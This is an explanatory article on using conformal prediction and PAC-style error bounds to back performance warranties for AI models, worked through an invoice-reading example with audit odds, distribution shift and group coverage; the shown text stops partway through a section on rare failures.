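# Can distribution-free statistical guarantees support warranties on the behaviour of deployed AI models?

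## What does a performance warranty promise, and what do statistical guarantees offer it?

A performance warranty on an AI model is a contractual promise that the model's measured performance in use will meet a stated threshold, with a remedy if it does not. Vendors give such warranties for models that flag fraudulent payments, predict loan defaults or strip personal details from documents. All these models make mistakes, so the promise concerns the error rate, which is the share of cases the model gets wrong over some period.

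A vendor who promises an error rate needs a reason to expect that rate on new cases. Distribution-free statistical guarantees offer one. They bound a model's error whatever the distribution of the data, provided that the cases in use arise in the same way as the test cases. Two families of methods produce these guarantees. Conformal prediction uses the ranks of past errors to give a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bounds put an upper limit on the error rate at a stated level of confidence. Neither requires knowledge of the model's inner workings, so both suit modern AI systems well. Whether they can support a warranty depends on the condition that cases in use arise in the same way as the test cases.

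### An invoice reader under warranty

Suppose a vendor sells a model that reads supplier invoices. The model extracts ten fields from each invoice, including the supplier's name, the amount due and the bank account, and passes them to the buyer's payment system. Before the sale, the vendor tested the model on 1,000 invoices that people had labelled correctly by hand. The model misread 20 of them, a test error rate of 2%.

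The vendor then warrants an error rate of at most 3% each month. Checking every invoice would be too expensive, so each month an auditor draws 500 at random, works out the correct reading of each and counts the mistakes. Fifteen mistakes in 500 is exactly 3%, so the warranty pays out if the auditor finds 16 or more.

### The parts of the promise

The parties first have to agree on a metric that defines what counts as an error. In the example, an invoice counts as wrong if the model gets any of its ten fields wrong. If each of the 20 faulty invoices had only one wrong field, the vendor could just as truthfully report 20 wrong fields out of 10,000, or 0.2%. The problem is worse in fraud detection. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. Warranties for such models therefore tend to measure the share of bad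 cases caught. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* (March 2026), Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic gave as examples a fraud model that must catch 98% of fraudulent transactions and a quality-control system that must find 95% of defects. Armilla AI, which assesses AI models and arranges insurance-backed warranties on them, reports in *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024) that the main metric for a product that removes personal data from documents was the percentage of personal details missed.

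The parties must also define the population, which is the set of cases over which they compute the rate. The invoice warranty might cover everything the buyer feeds to the model, or only typed invoices in English from existing suppliers. The narrower warranty is easier to keep but less useful to the buyer, because it covers fewer cases.

The trigger threshold is the measured error rate above which the warranty pays, here 3%. Bertram told the Gazette that Mosaic sets no standard figure and that the number depends on the model and on what its vendor has promised the customer. The threshold means little without the measuring period. If the error rate is 2% for eleven months and 6% for one month, with equal volumes each month, the annual average is about 2.3%, so a warranty measured by the year would pay nothing for the month in which errors tripled.

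*AI Warranty Coverage* (2024), a guide from the American insurance wholesaler One80, summarises the remedy and claims procedure in a warranty from Armilla. The warranty covers the metrics in Armilla's assessment report on the model. If the model falls short, the buyer must notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before making a claim. The claim must include the data needed to reproduce the results, the expected results and access to the version of the model in production. Payment follows a schedule agreed in advance, up to $1 million per contract. Other warranties compensate for proven losses instead. Armilla AI (2025) described one that compensates for verified losses if a lending model's accuracy falls below the verified threshold. The difference matters to the invoice buyer because sixteen misread invoices might cost a great deal, or nothing if a clerk catches them.

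Finally, One80's terms exclude failures caused by a hosting outage, use outside the vendor's terms of service or force majeure, among others. American insurance law pushes vendors towards such exclusions. The lawyers Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, explain that a regulator may treat a guarantee as insurance, which requires a licence, if it covers risks outside the offeror's control or is more than incidental to the offeror's main business. They call this a legal grey area and advise vendors to exclude chance events beyond their reasonable control. A vendor could argue that these include a sudden change in the buyer's invoices, which is the kind of event the buyer would most like protection against.

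### Service-level agreements, liability insurance and advertised accuracy

Business software usually comes with a service-level agreement, which is structured much like a warranty. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Amazon's service for running AI models. The metric is monthly uptime, the threshold is 99.9%, and the remedy is a credit of 10% to 100% of the month's charges. But the agreement defines an "error" as a request that returns a code 500, the standard signal of a server failure, so a model that promptly gives wrong answers still has perfect uptime. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector Service Level Agreement* (2022) doesn't count wrong predictions as errors either, even though the service's whole purpose is prediction. If it scores a fraudulent payment as harmless, it has still processed the request. Cost is probably part of the reason. Servers log their own failures,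 but a person has to check an invoice to find the right answer before anyone can count a wrong one.

Technology liability insurance covers third-party claims for negligence, as the American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) explains, and the opacity of some AI models makes negligence hard to establish. A performance warranty, by contrast, requires no finding of fault. If the auditor counts sixteen errors, the vendor owes the remedy even if it built and tested the model with perfect care. The reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its AI cover requires "no legal liability element". Lloyd's, the London insurance market, lists Armilla's product warranty and Armilla's AI liability insurance as separate products.

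An advertised accuracy figure often doesn't specify which inputs it covers or what the customer is owed if the product falls short. Workado, an American company, sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to a 2025 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The advertisement did not specify the kind of text to which the 98% applied. The final order, as the FTC describes it, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim at the time it makes the claim. Unlike a warranty, the order does not entitle a customer to a fixed payment when the detector's accuracy falls below 98%.

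### Distribution-free does not mean assumption-free

The vendor of the invoice reader has seen 20 errors in 1,000 invoices and wants to know what that implies for next month. These invoices are its calibration set, which means they are labelled cases, kept out of training, from which it can compute a guarantee. If the vendor tries twenty versions of the model on these invoices and sells the one with the fewest mistakes, that version's score is partly due to luck, so keeping the invoices out of training is not quite enough. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer only when they seem reliable enough. It lists what the designer must fix before drawing the sample that certifies such a model, including the score by which the model ranks its own reliability, the groups of cases that will get separate guarantees, and the distribution from which the sample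 comes.

The buyer cares about the model's long-run error rate on the kind of invoices it will process. The 2% is an estimate of that rate from one sample, and another 1,000 invoices might have produced 14 errors or 27. A confidence level accounts for this uncertainty. If many vendors each use their own random test set and a method with 95% confidence to compute an upper limit on their model's error rate, at least 95% of them will get a limit at or above the true rate. The rest will get a limit that is too low because their models made unusually few errors on the test sets, and they can't detect this from their own data.

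This is one reason to warrant a 3% error rate when the test showed 2%. The amount of testing a warranty needs depends largely on the gap between the true error rate and the promised limit. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labelled cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%, for fifty groups at once. Each group needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

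This arithmetic doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, but it does need an assumption linking the test cases to future ones. The weakest such assumption in common use is exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes informally as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. If the 1,000 test invoices and one new invoice are exchangeable, and all 1,001 are ranked by how badly the model does on them, the new invoice is equally likely to take any rank, ties aside. Conformal prediction is based on this property, which here means that the new invoice has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the worst.

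Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the textbook one that cases are independent draws from one fixed source, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also notes. For example, every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally likely, so cards dealt from it are exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

The monthly auditor also draws without replacement. Drawing 500 invoices at random from the month's pile makes them exchangeable with the invoices left behind, whatever the pile contains, so the random draw is enough to justify conclusions about the whole month. The vendor cannot do the same when it signs the warranty, because next month's invoices do not exist yet. To apply the test results to future use, it has to assume that the buyer's business will produce invoices exchangeable with those in the test set.

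The term "distribution-free" hides the assumption of exchangeability from a casual reader. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the term because the guarantee holds for any shape of distribution, any quality of model and any sample size. These properties are valuable, but they depend on exchangeability. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested certified error limits for models that detect machine faults and faked media. When random splits of the data made the calibration and test cases exchangeable, the limits failed in 2 of 3,000 runs on real model scores, although the method allowed failure in up to 10%. Calibrating on some types of machine and then using the model on others breaks exchangeability. As a precaution, one can compute a threshold for each tested type and apply the strictest, but the paper notes that this gives no formal guarantee for an untested type.

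### How use departs from testing

The first threat to the invoice warranty is shifted data. The 1,000 test invoices are evidence about similar invoices, and the buyer's may stop being similar. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two forms of shift. Covariate shift changes which inputs arrive, but not the right answer for any given input. This would happen if the buyer took over a rival and started to receive photographs of handwritten invoices. Concept shift, which the slides call by its other common name, concept drift, changes the relation between input and right answer. For example, the buyer's accountants might decide that "amount due" should exclude tax, so that an invoice identical to one in the test set has a new correct reading. Unlike covariate shift, concept shift may leave no trace in the inputs, in which case it is discovered only when someone checks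 answers. The American Bar Association's article illustrates the risk with a hypothetical fraud model whose error rate is 10% on test data but 20% in one month of use, because the associations in the data have changed.

Adversarial inputs threaten the promise because an attacker chooses them to make the model fail, so they are not a random sample. A fraudster might lay out an invoice so that people see one bank account and the model extracts another. A guarantee can still cover hostile inputs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies language models that grade the output of other models, obtains a meaningful bound on a collection of attempts to make models break their safety rules. The bound covers only attacks from the same distribution as that collection, so it stops applying when the attackers' methods change.

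A model update threatens the promise because the 20 errors in 1,000 were made by the old model and are little evidence of how the new one will perform. According to the same paper, its certificates lapse if the model, the sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes, and must then be recomputed on newly labelled cases. Contracts also have to address updates, and Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise vendors to specify whether retraining resets the coverage.

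One80's summary of terms excludes each of these departures. The warranty does not apply if the buyer feeds the model data that are missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading relative to the data Armilla evaluated, if an adversarial attack causes the failure, or if the vendor has modified the model in a way that changes its performance. Under these terms, the invoice buyer would be covered in months when the statistical assumptions roughly hold and would carry much of the risk in other months.

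## How are conformal and PAC-style guarantees computed?

Both kinds of guarantee start from a trained model, which stays fixed, and a calibration set of labelled cases. The vendor runs the model on these cases and records how badly it does on each. The vendor then uses the results either to choose a setting, such as how confident the model must be before it answers, or to calculate a limit on the error rate of the model as it stands. The methods differ in the kinds of error they can handle and in how they account for random variation in the calibration set.

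### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, in four steps. Suppose the buyer of the invoice reader has 200 approved suppliers, and the model gives each a probability of having sent a given invoice. The vendor has 999 labelled invoices and wants the model's answer to miss the true supplier at most 5% of the time.

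1. The vendor chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave to that answer.
2. The vendor computes the score of the true supplier on each of the 999 invoices and ranks the scores from smallest to largest.
3. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the allowed error level. Here 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
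4. For each new invoice, the model returns every supplier whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 950th smallest score is 0.88, the answer contains every supplier to which the model gives a probability of at least 12%. On a clean invoice, the model might give one supplier 97%, so the answer contains only that supplier. On a smudged invoice, it might give three suppliers 45%, 30% and 15%, so the answer contains all three.

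*Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* (Tibshirani, 2022) proves that this works using ranks. If the new invoice and the 999 calibration invoices are exchangeable, the new invoice's score, which is still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the 950 smallest scores, in which case it is at or below the threshold and the set contains the true supplier. The average coverage, meaning the share of answers that contain the truth, is therefore at least 95%. If no two scores tie, it is also at most 95.1%, so the method is only slightly conservative.

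The argument holds for any model and any distribution of invoices, but it requires treating the new invoice and the calibration invoices alike. A model usually does better on the cases it learned from, so scores on its own training data would be too low and the threshold too strict. The calibration set must also be large enough. With 18 cases and a 5% error level, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so the only safe answer is the full list of 200 suppliers.

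### Conformal risk control

Some errors come in degrees. A model that marks tumours on a scan can miss 3% of a tumour's pixels or 60% of them, and a count of right and wrong answers hides the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal method to such losses. The model needs a setting, λ, that makes it more cautious as it rises. For the tumour model, a higher λ means that it marks more pixels. The vendor uses the smallest λ for which

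n/(n + 1) × (mean loss on the calibration set at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss a single case can cause and α is now the limit on the expected loss. The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 cases, with the unseen case entered at its worst possible value.

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. With 999 cases and a 5% limit, the formula allows at most 49 misses in the calibration set, so the threshold is again the 950th smallest score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Theoretical Foundations* that split conformal prediction is the special case of conformal risk control for this loss.

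The 2022 paper tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the expected share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was just under the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

The term B/(n + 1) matters for warranties that compensate the buyer's proven losses. If one misread invoice can cost up to $100,000 (B) and the vendor has 999 calibration invoices (n), the term equals $100, and the method cannot certify an expected loss below $100 per invoice even if the model made no mistakes in calibration. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that no useful distribution-free upper bound on the mean exists for losses that can be arbitrarily large,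 so a vendor who wants to bound expected compensation this way has to cap it.

### Why the loss must be monotone

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss on each case never rises as λ rises. Suppose the vendor could see the new case too, and picked the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is no different from the others on average, so its expected loss at that λ would also be at most α. But the vendor cannot see the new case and assumes its loss is the maximum, B, so the formula gives a λ that is the same or higher. The expected loss is still at most α if raising λ never increases the loss. Without that condition the argument fails, and the 2022 paper gives an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B.

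This restriction affects abstention, which is probably the most natural way to use a guarantee in a product that gives single answers. Suppose the invoice reader answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a clerk. The buyer cares about the error rate among the invoices the model answers. If raising the threshold sends the clerk 30 more invoices, all of which the model had read correctly, that error rate goes up.

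*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount that depends on how stable the selection procedure is. For a model that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, the vendor removes each calibration case in turn, recomputes the threshold and counts how many places it moves in the ranking of confidence scores. The excess is at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1), where α is the target, n is the number of calibration cases and E[K] is the expected value of the largest move. With a 3% target, 999 calibration cases and an expected largest move of five places, the guaranteed limit rises to almost 4%. The vendor has to estimate E[K], for instance by resampling the calibration data, so a limit computed this way is no longer strictly guaranteed.

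Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead base their bound on the number of settings from which the vendor chooses. With m settings and n independent calibration cases, the excess over the target is at most of the order of √((log m)/n), provided that the most cautious setting meets the target on average. They also prove that no bound of a smaller order can hold in general for this selection rule. For 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. A vendor can subtract this bound from its target in advance. To guarantee 3% with 10,000 cases, it would aim for 1.2%, but with 1,000 cases the bound is larger than the target itself. The correction is tolerable for a 20% limit but large relative to the low error rates that warranties tend to promise.

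### The exact binomial bound

The simplest PAC-style guarantee is for a fixed model with no setting to tune, such as the original invoice reader, which misread 20 of 1,000 invoices.

Each possible true error rate implies some probability of seeing 20 errors or fewer. If the true rate were 2%, a result this good would be more likely than not. If it were 4%, the result would be a freak. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the probability falls to exactly 5%:

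Σ (k = 0 to 20) C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k invoices are wrong. The solution is about 2.9%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that it comes from inverting a one-sided test, which rejects any error rate above the bound as too high to fit the data.

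The test therefore only just supports the vendor's 3% threshold, since 21 errors would have raised the bound to 3.01%. The bound also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives 5.9% for the same 20 errors. Bates and colleagues say that one should always use the exact binomial bound when each output is scored only as right or wrong.

The binomial formula is valid only if the cases are independent, not just exchangeable, and the vendor fixed the model before looking at the calibration data. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses the bound to choose the threshold for a prediction set, and notes that choosing it with the same calibration data requires a further argument.

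### Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn Then Test

Bates and colleagues' method, risk-controlling prediction sets, works for losses that fall as the answer sets grow. It computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting, then picks the least cautious setting at which the bound is below the target and stays below it at every more cautious setting. Checking many settings requires no statistical correction, because the method can choose a setting that is too lax only if the bound is too low at the setting where the true risk exactly equals the target. This happens with probability at most δ, the chosen failure probability.

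The method can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. In a stylised example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues set the loss at 100 for leaving a stroke out of the set of possible diagnoses and at 0.1 for leaving out "normal". A diagnosis with a high loss can then stay in the set even when the model assigns it a low probability.

Abstention needs a different method, because its error rate is not monotone. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses a series of statistical tests, one for each candidate setting, that start from the hypothesis that the setting's risk exceeds the target. The vendor computes a p-value for each setting, which is small when the calibration results would be surprising under that hypothesis, and keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting kept meets the target, so the vendor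 may choose any of them. If no settings are kept, the method certifies nothing.

When many settings are tested, one may pass by luck, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by that number. Suppose the vendor wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 3%, and 1,000 calibration invoices clear a confidence threshold. The threshold passes if the model misreads at most 20 of them, but that limit drops to 13 if the threshold is one of 100 being tested.

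A vendor who can guess which settings are safest can avoid dividing δ among them. The vendor fixes an order before looking at the data, say from the highest confidence threshold to the lowest, tests each setting at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. A vendor who looks at the results before picking the order loses the guarantee.

### An average over calibration sets, or confidence in one

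Conformal and PAC-style guarantees differ even when they use the same calibration cases and the same 5% limit. A conformal guarantee says that the risk is within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the vendor might have drawn. A PAC-style guarantee says, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true risk is within the limit for the product calibrated on the set the vendor actually drew.

Once the calibration set is fixed, the model with its threshold has a definite long-run coverage, which varies from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage, which Vovk derived. For the example with 999 invoices, if no scores tie, it is a Beta(950, 50) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If many vendors each followed the four steps with 999 invoices of their own, about 48% would have a long-run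 error rate above 5%, and one in twenty would have a rate above 6.2%.

Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, describes this variability as negligible when the calibration set is big enough, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. That may be too few for a warranty. A vendor that promised a 5% error rate and has a true rate of 6.2% makes almost a quarter more errors than it promised until it recalibrates, and vendors with luckier calibration sets won't compensate it for the difference.

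Risk-controlling prediction sets would protect the vendor better, though the answer sets would be slightly larger. To have 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, the vendor can accept only 38 misses among the 999 calibration invoices instead of 49, which moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 961st. This seems the better choice for a warranty on one product that is calibrated once. An insurer with a large portfolio of independently calibrated models might prefer the conformal average, since good and bad calibration draws would partly cancel out. The conformal calculation can also run in reverse, with the answer sets fixed first and the error rate calculated from the calibration data. Either way, the guaranteed rate is an average over inputs, so it doesn't determine the error rate for a single buyer or the chance of a rare failure.

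### What the guarantee costs

These methods all reach the promised error rate by changing what the model outputs, without making it better at reading invoices, and the buyer bears the burden of that change.

In conformal prediction, a less accurate model can still reach the target coverage, but it tends to produce larger answer sets. Tibshirani reports simulations with 200 data points and 2,000 input variables, in which five quite different prediction algorithms all achieved coverage very close to the 90% target. The less accurate algorithms tended to produce wider intervals, but they could not be identified from their coverage.

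The guarantee is valid even if the model is useless. Suppose a faulty invoice reader assigns random scores to the 200 suppliers. Split conformal prediction still uses the 950th smallest score as its cutoff, and about 95% of random scores fall below it. Each invoice then gets a random list of about 190 suppliers. The list contains the right supplier 95% of the time, so the vendor could truthfully warrant the product at a 5% error rate.

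Other products meet their guarantee by filtering their output. *Learn then Test* includes a model that lists the objects in a photograph, with a limit of 20% on the average share of listed objects that are not there. The method meets the limit by dropping uncertain objects from the list, including some that are in the picture. Limiting missed cases can instead add false alarms. A fraud model can catch 98% of fraudulent payments if it flags enough payments, but someone then has to deal with the false alarms. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in tumour marking, where limiting the share of missed tumour could produce many false positives. The paper adds the risk-control step to training, so that the model learns to meet the limit with less loss of performance. This improved average performance, but it requires access to the model's training,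 which a buyer or an insurer rarely has.

Abstention can lower a model's error rate, but it sends work back to people. Suppose a weaker invoice reader misreads 60 of 1,000 calibration invoices, or 6%. At a confidence threshold fixed in advance, it abstains on 200 invoices, including 45 of the 60 it would have misread. That leaves 15 errors in 800 answers, and the exact binomial bound is about 2.9%, the same as for the better model. But the buyer still needs clerks for a fifth of its invoices. If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, abstaining on 200 invoices would remove only about 12 errors, and the error rate on the rest would stay near 6%. Raising the threshold would not help unless the model answered almost nothing.

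A system can use conformal sets to decide when to abstain, accepting an answer when the set contains one name and calling a clerk otherwise. The 5% limit applies to misses across all sets, so the error rate among accepted answers can exceed it. If 5% of all sets miss, half the sets contain one name, and all the misses fall among them, the error rate on accepted answers is 10%.

A vendor can therefore meet a warranty that states only an error rate by giving long lists or refusing often. The buyer needs a second limit, such as a maximum average set size or a minimum share of invoices that the model must answer. Learn Then Test can certify two limits together by keeping only the settings that pass a test for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that could reject unfamiliar pictures. They limited wrongful rejections of ordinary pictures to 5% and misses among accepted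 pictures to 1%, and allowed a 10% chance that either limit would be exceeded. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the failure rate was 10%, equal to the rate allowed.

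## What does a guaranteed average say about one buyer, one month or a rare failure?

Suppose that after the invoice reader is sold, invoices keep arriving from the same source as the test invoices, nobody tampers with them, and the vendor doesn't change the model. The statistical guarantees then hold in full, but they describe long-run averages. The buyer has a contract that pays by the month, has its own mix of invoices, and fears some mistakes far more than others.

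### One month

Suppose the model's true error rate is exactly 2%, comfortably below the promised 3%. The auditor can expect ten errors in 500 invoices, but the count varies from month to month. The warranty pays at 16 errors or more, and the chance of that is

1 − Σ (k = 0 to 15) C(500, k) 0.02ᵏ 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 4.7%

This is about one month in 21. Over a year, the chance of at least one payout is 1 − 0.953¹², or 44%. A vendor with 100 such buyers should expect about 56 payouts a year on a model that is better than promised.

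The vendor can also benefit from luck. If the true error rate is 4%, the auditor still finds 15 errors or fewer in 15% of months. Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect a sample from each batch of goods. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, and gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both. The invoice audit's risks are within that range in any single month, but the vendor is audited twelve times a year, which raises its chance of failing at least once.

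The parties can change the odds through the terms of the audit:

| Audit and trigger threshold | Chance that a 2% model triggers a payout in one period | Chance of at least one such payout in a year | Chance that a 4% model passes in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a month, pays above 3% | 4.7% | 44% | 15% |
| 500 a month, pays above 4% | 0.14% | 1.7% | 56% |
| 2,000 a month, pays above 3% | 0.11% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
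| 500 a month, assessed quarterly, pays above 3% | 0.36% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

A higher trigger threshold protects the vendor but leaves the buyer less protected. A larger audit protects both, but someone has to label four times as many invoices. Quarterly assessment gives most of the same benefit with no extra labelling, though the buyer waits longer for any payout and the average can hide a bad month. The vendor could also keep the original terms, but it would need a true error rate of about 1.5%, half the promised limit, to bring the yearly chance of an undeserved payout down to about 5%.

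In practice the vendor doesn't know its true error rate, so uncertainty from the calibration set adds to the chance variation in each month's cases. For split conformal prediction, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact distribution of the share of misses in a batch of future cases. Suppose the model that lists possible suppliers is calibrated on 999 invoices to miss the true supplier at most 5% of the time. In a batch of 500, the number of misses has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 4.9 if the long-run miss rate were known to be exactly 5%. A vendor that set the trigger threshold at 5%, the same figure as the conformal target, would pay in about 45% of months on average, even with the conformal guarantee holding.

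More calibration data removes only part of this variation. Marques F. calculates that the vendor needs 1,806 calibration cases to be 95% sure that long-run coverage is within one percentage point of 95%, and 7,278 to be equally sure that it is within half a point. The monthly count would still vary, because the auditor checks only 500 invoices.

### One buyer

Suppose the vendor has twenty buyers with equal volumes, and it drew its test invoices at random from all of them. The model misreads 1.5% of the invoices of nineteen buyers, but 11.5% of those of the twentieth, a builders' merchant whose suppliers write their invoices by hand. The average is 2%, so the vendor's test result is accurate, yet the merchant's error rate is almost six times as high. The vendor will pay the merchant practically every month if the warranty is based on each buyer's own invoices, but never if it is based on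 the average over all customers.

In the worst case, every error the model makes would fall on the merchant. Because the merchant has 5% of the volume, its error rate would then be 2% ÷ 5%, or 40%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limit in general form: when the average miss rate is α, the miss rate for a group that makes up a share π of all cases can exceed α by at most α(1 − π)/π. A guaranteed average therefore gives small groups hardly any protection, although it protects large groups reasonably well.

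Statisticians call a guarantee of this kind marginal, because it averages over all inputs. The error rate can still be higher for some kinds of input than for others, as Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* using a standard collection of 4,601 emails. He calibrated a spam filter on 999 of them with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the filter's answer sets missed the right label for 5.75% of all messages on average, but for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of legitimate email.

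Zhong and colleagues found larger gaps in forecasts of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. With a 95% target and one threshold for all patients, the forecast ranges contained the true value in only 87.5% of visits by the patients with the most severe symptoms in one cohort. That is two and a half times the promised error rate, although it is based on only 40 visits. Across both cohorts, groups with high genetic risk or severe disease fell 6.1 percentage points short on average, while groups defined by age, sex, education or race showed no average shortfall. A buyer with unusually difficult cases would probably get below-average coverage too.

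### A promise for every invoice

The buyer might ask for a guarantee that holds for each invoice, whatever it looks like. Vovk proved that no distribution-free method can give a useful guarantee of this kind, adapting a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

Suppose that, for some kind of invoice, the method leaves one supplier, Acme, off its list more than 5% of the time. Consider a class of such invoices so narrow that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. Every invoice in that class might come from Acme. The calibration data would look the same if they did, so the method would produce the same lists and miss the true supplier too often. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold in that case too, so the method must list Acme at least 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 199 suppliers. The average list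 must therefore contain at least 190 names, which is no better than the lists from a model that assigns its scores at random.

When the answer is a number rather than a name, the method has to give intervals of infinite average length. The only exception is an input that recurs exactly, because the vendor can then calibrate on its earlier occurrences, but scanned invoices almost never repeat pixel for pixel.

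In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker promise of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one tenth of the cases, the miss rate there is only 0.5% ÷ 10%, or 5%. They proved that no distribution-free method can give meaningfully shorter intervals on average, because the number of possible groups is unlimited and the method has to guard against the one in which the mistakes gather. By the same crude route, a vendor who wanted to promise an error rate of at most 3% on any tenth of its invoices would need an overall error rate of 0.3%.

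### Groups named in advance

Useful guarantees become possible again when the parties name the groups before calibration. The simplest method computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's own cases. Vovk did this for spam and legitimate email, comparing each possible label only with calibration messages that had that label, and the miss rates were 5.2% and 5.1%.

When groups are calibrated separately, each needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% target, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100. Even with 99 cases, a group's long-run miss rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around the 5% target. When groups in the Alzheimer's study were too small for a finite valid threshold, Zhong and colleagues used the largest score they had seen, because an infinitely wide forecast does not help a doctor. Separate calibration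 then lowered coverage for the patients with the most severe symptoms from 87.5% to 72.5%.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, also report that calibrating groups separately can make coverage less even. They predicted Americans' attitudes to AI with a 90% target and compared twelve groups defined by race and education, the smallest with 32 calibration cases. The gap between the best-covered and worst-covered group averaged 13.5 points with one threshold for everyone and 14.7 with separate thresholds. Much of this gap is probably noise, because coverage measured on 32 people can easily move by five points by chance. When each group's coverage was averaged over 100 random splits, it ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% under the single threshold. Separate thresholds raised the worst-covered group to 92.5%, but lengthened its answer sets by an average of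 0.44 labels on a five-label scale.

Separate thresholds also require groups that don't overlap, whereas an invoice can be both handwritten and in French. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solved this by fitting a single threshold rule that adds an adjustment for each group an input belongs to. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every named group. It is also at most

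1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) × P(group))

where |G| is the number of groups, n the number of calibration cases and P(group) the group's share of all cases. The last term limits how much longer than necessary the answers can become. For ten groups, 9,999 calibration invoices and a buyer with 5% of the volume, it is two percentage points. With 999 invoices it is twenty points, so the formula no longer rules out very long lists for that buyer.

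A buyer is a group that the vendor can name in advance. The most direct way to protect the builders' merchant is to test the model on a random sample of the merchant's own invoices before anyone signs, and to compute the exact binomial bound from that sample alone. Testing 1,000 invoices for each of twenty buyers would require 20,000 labels instead of 1,000. This is a large expense for the vendor, but it may cost less than a warranty that pays out every month. None of these methods protects a group that nobody named in advance.

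### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the buyer wants almost none, such as a payment to a stranger's bank account. Suppose the vendor tests n invoices and sees no such failure. At a true failure rate p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence comes from a short equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

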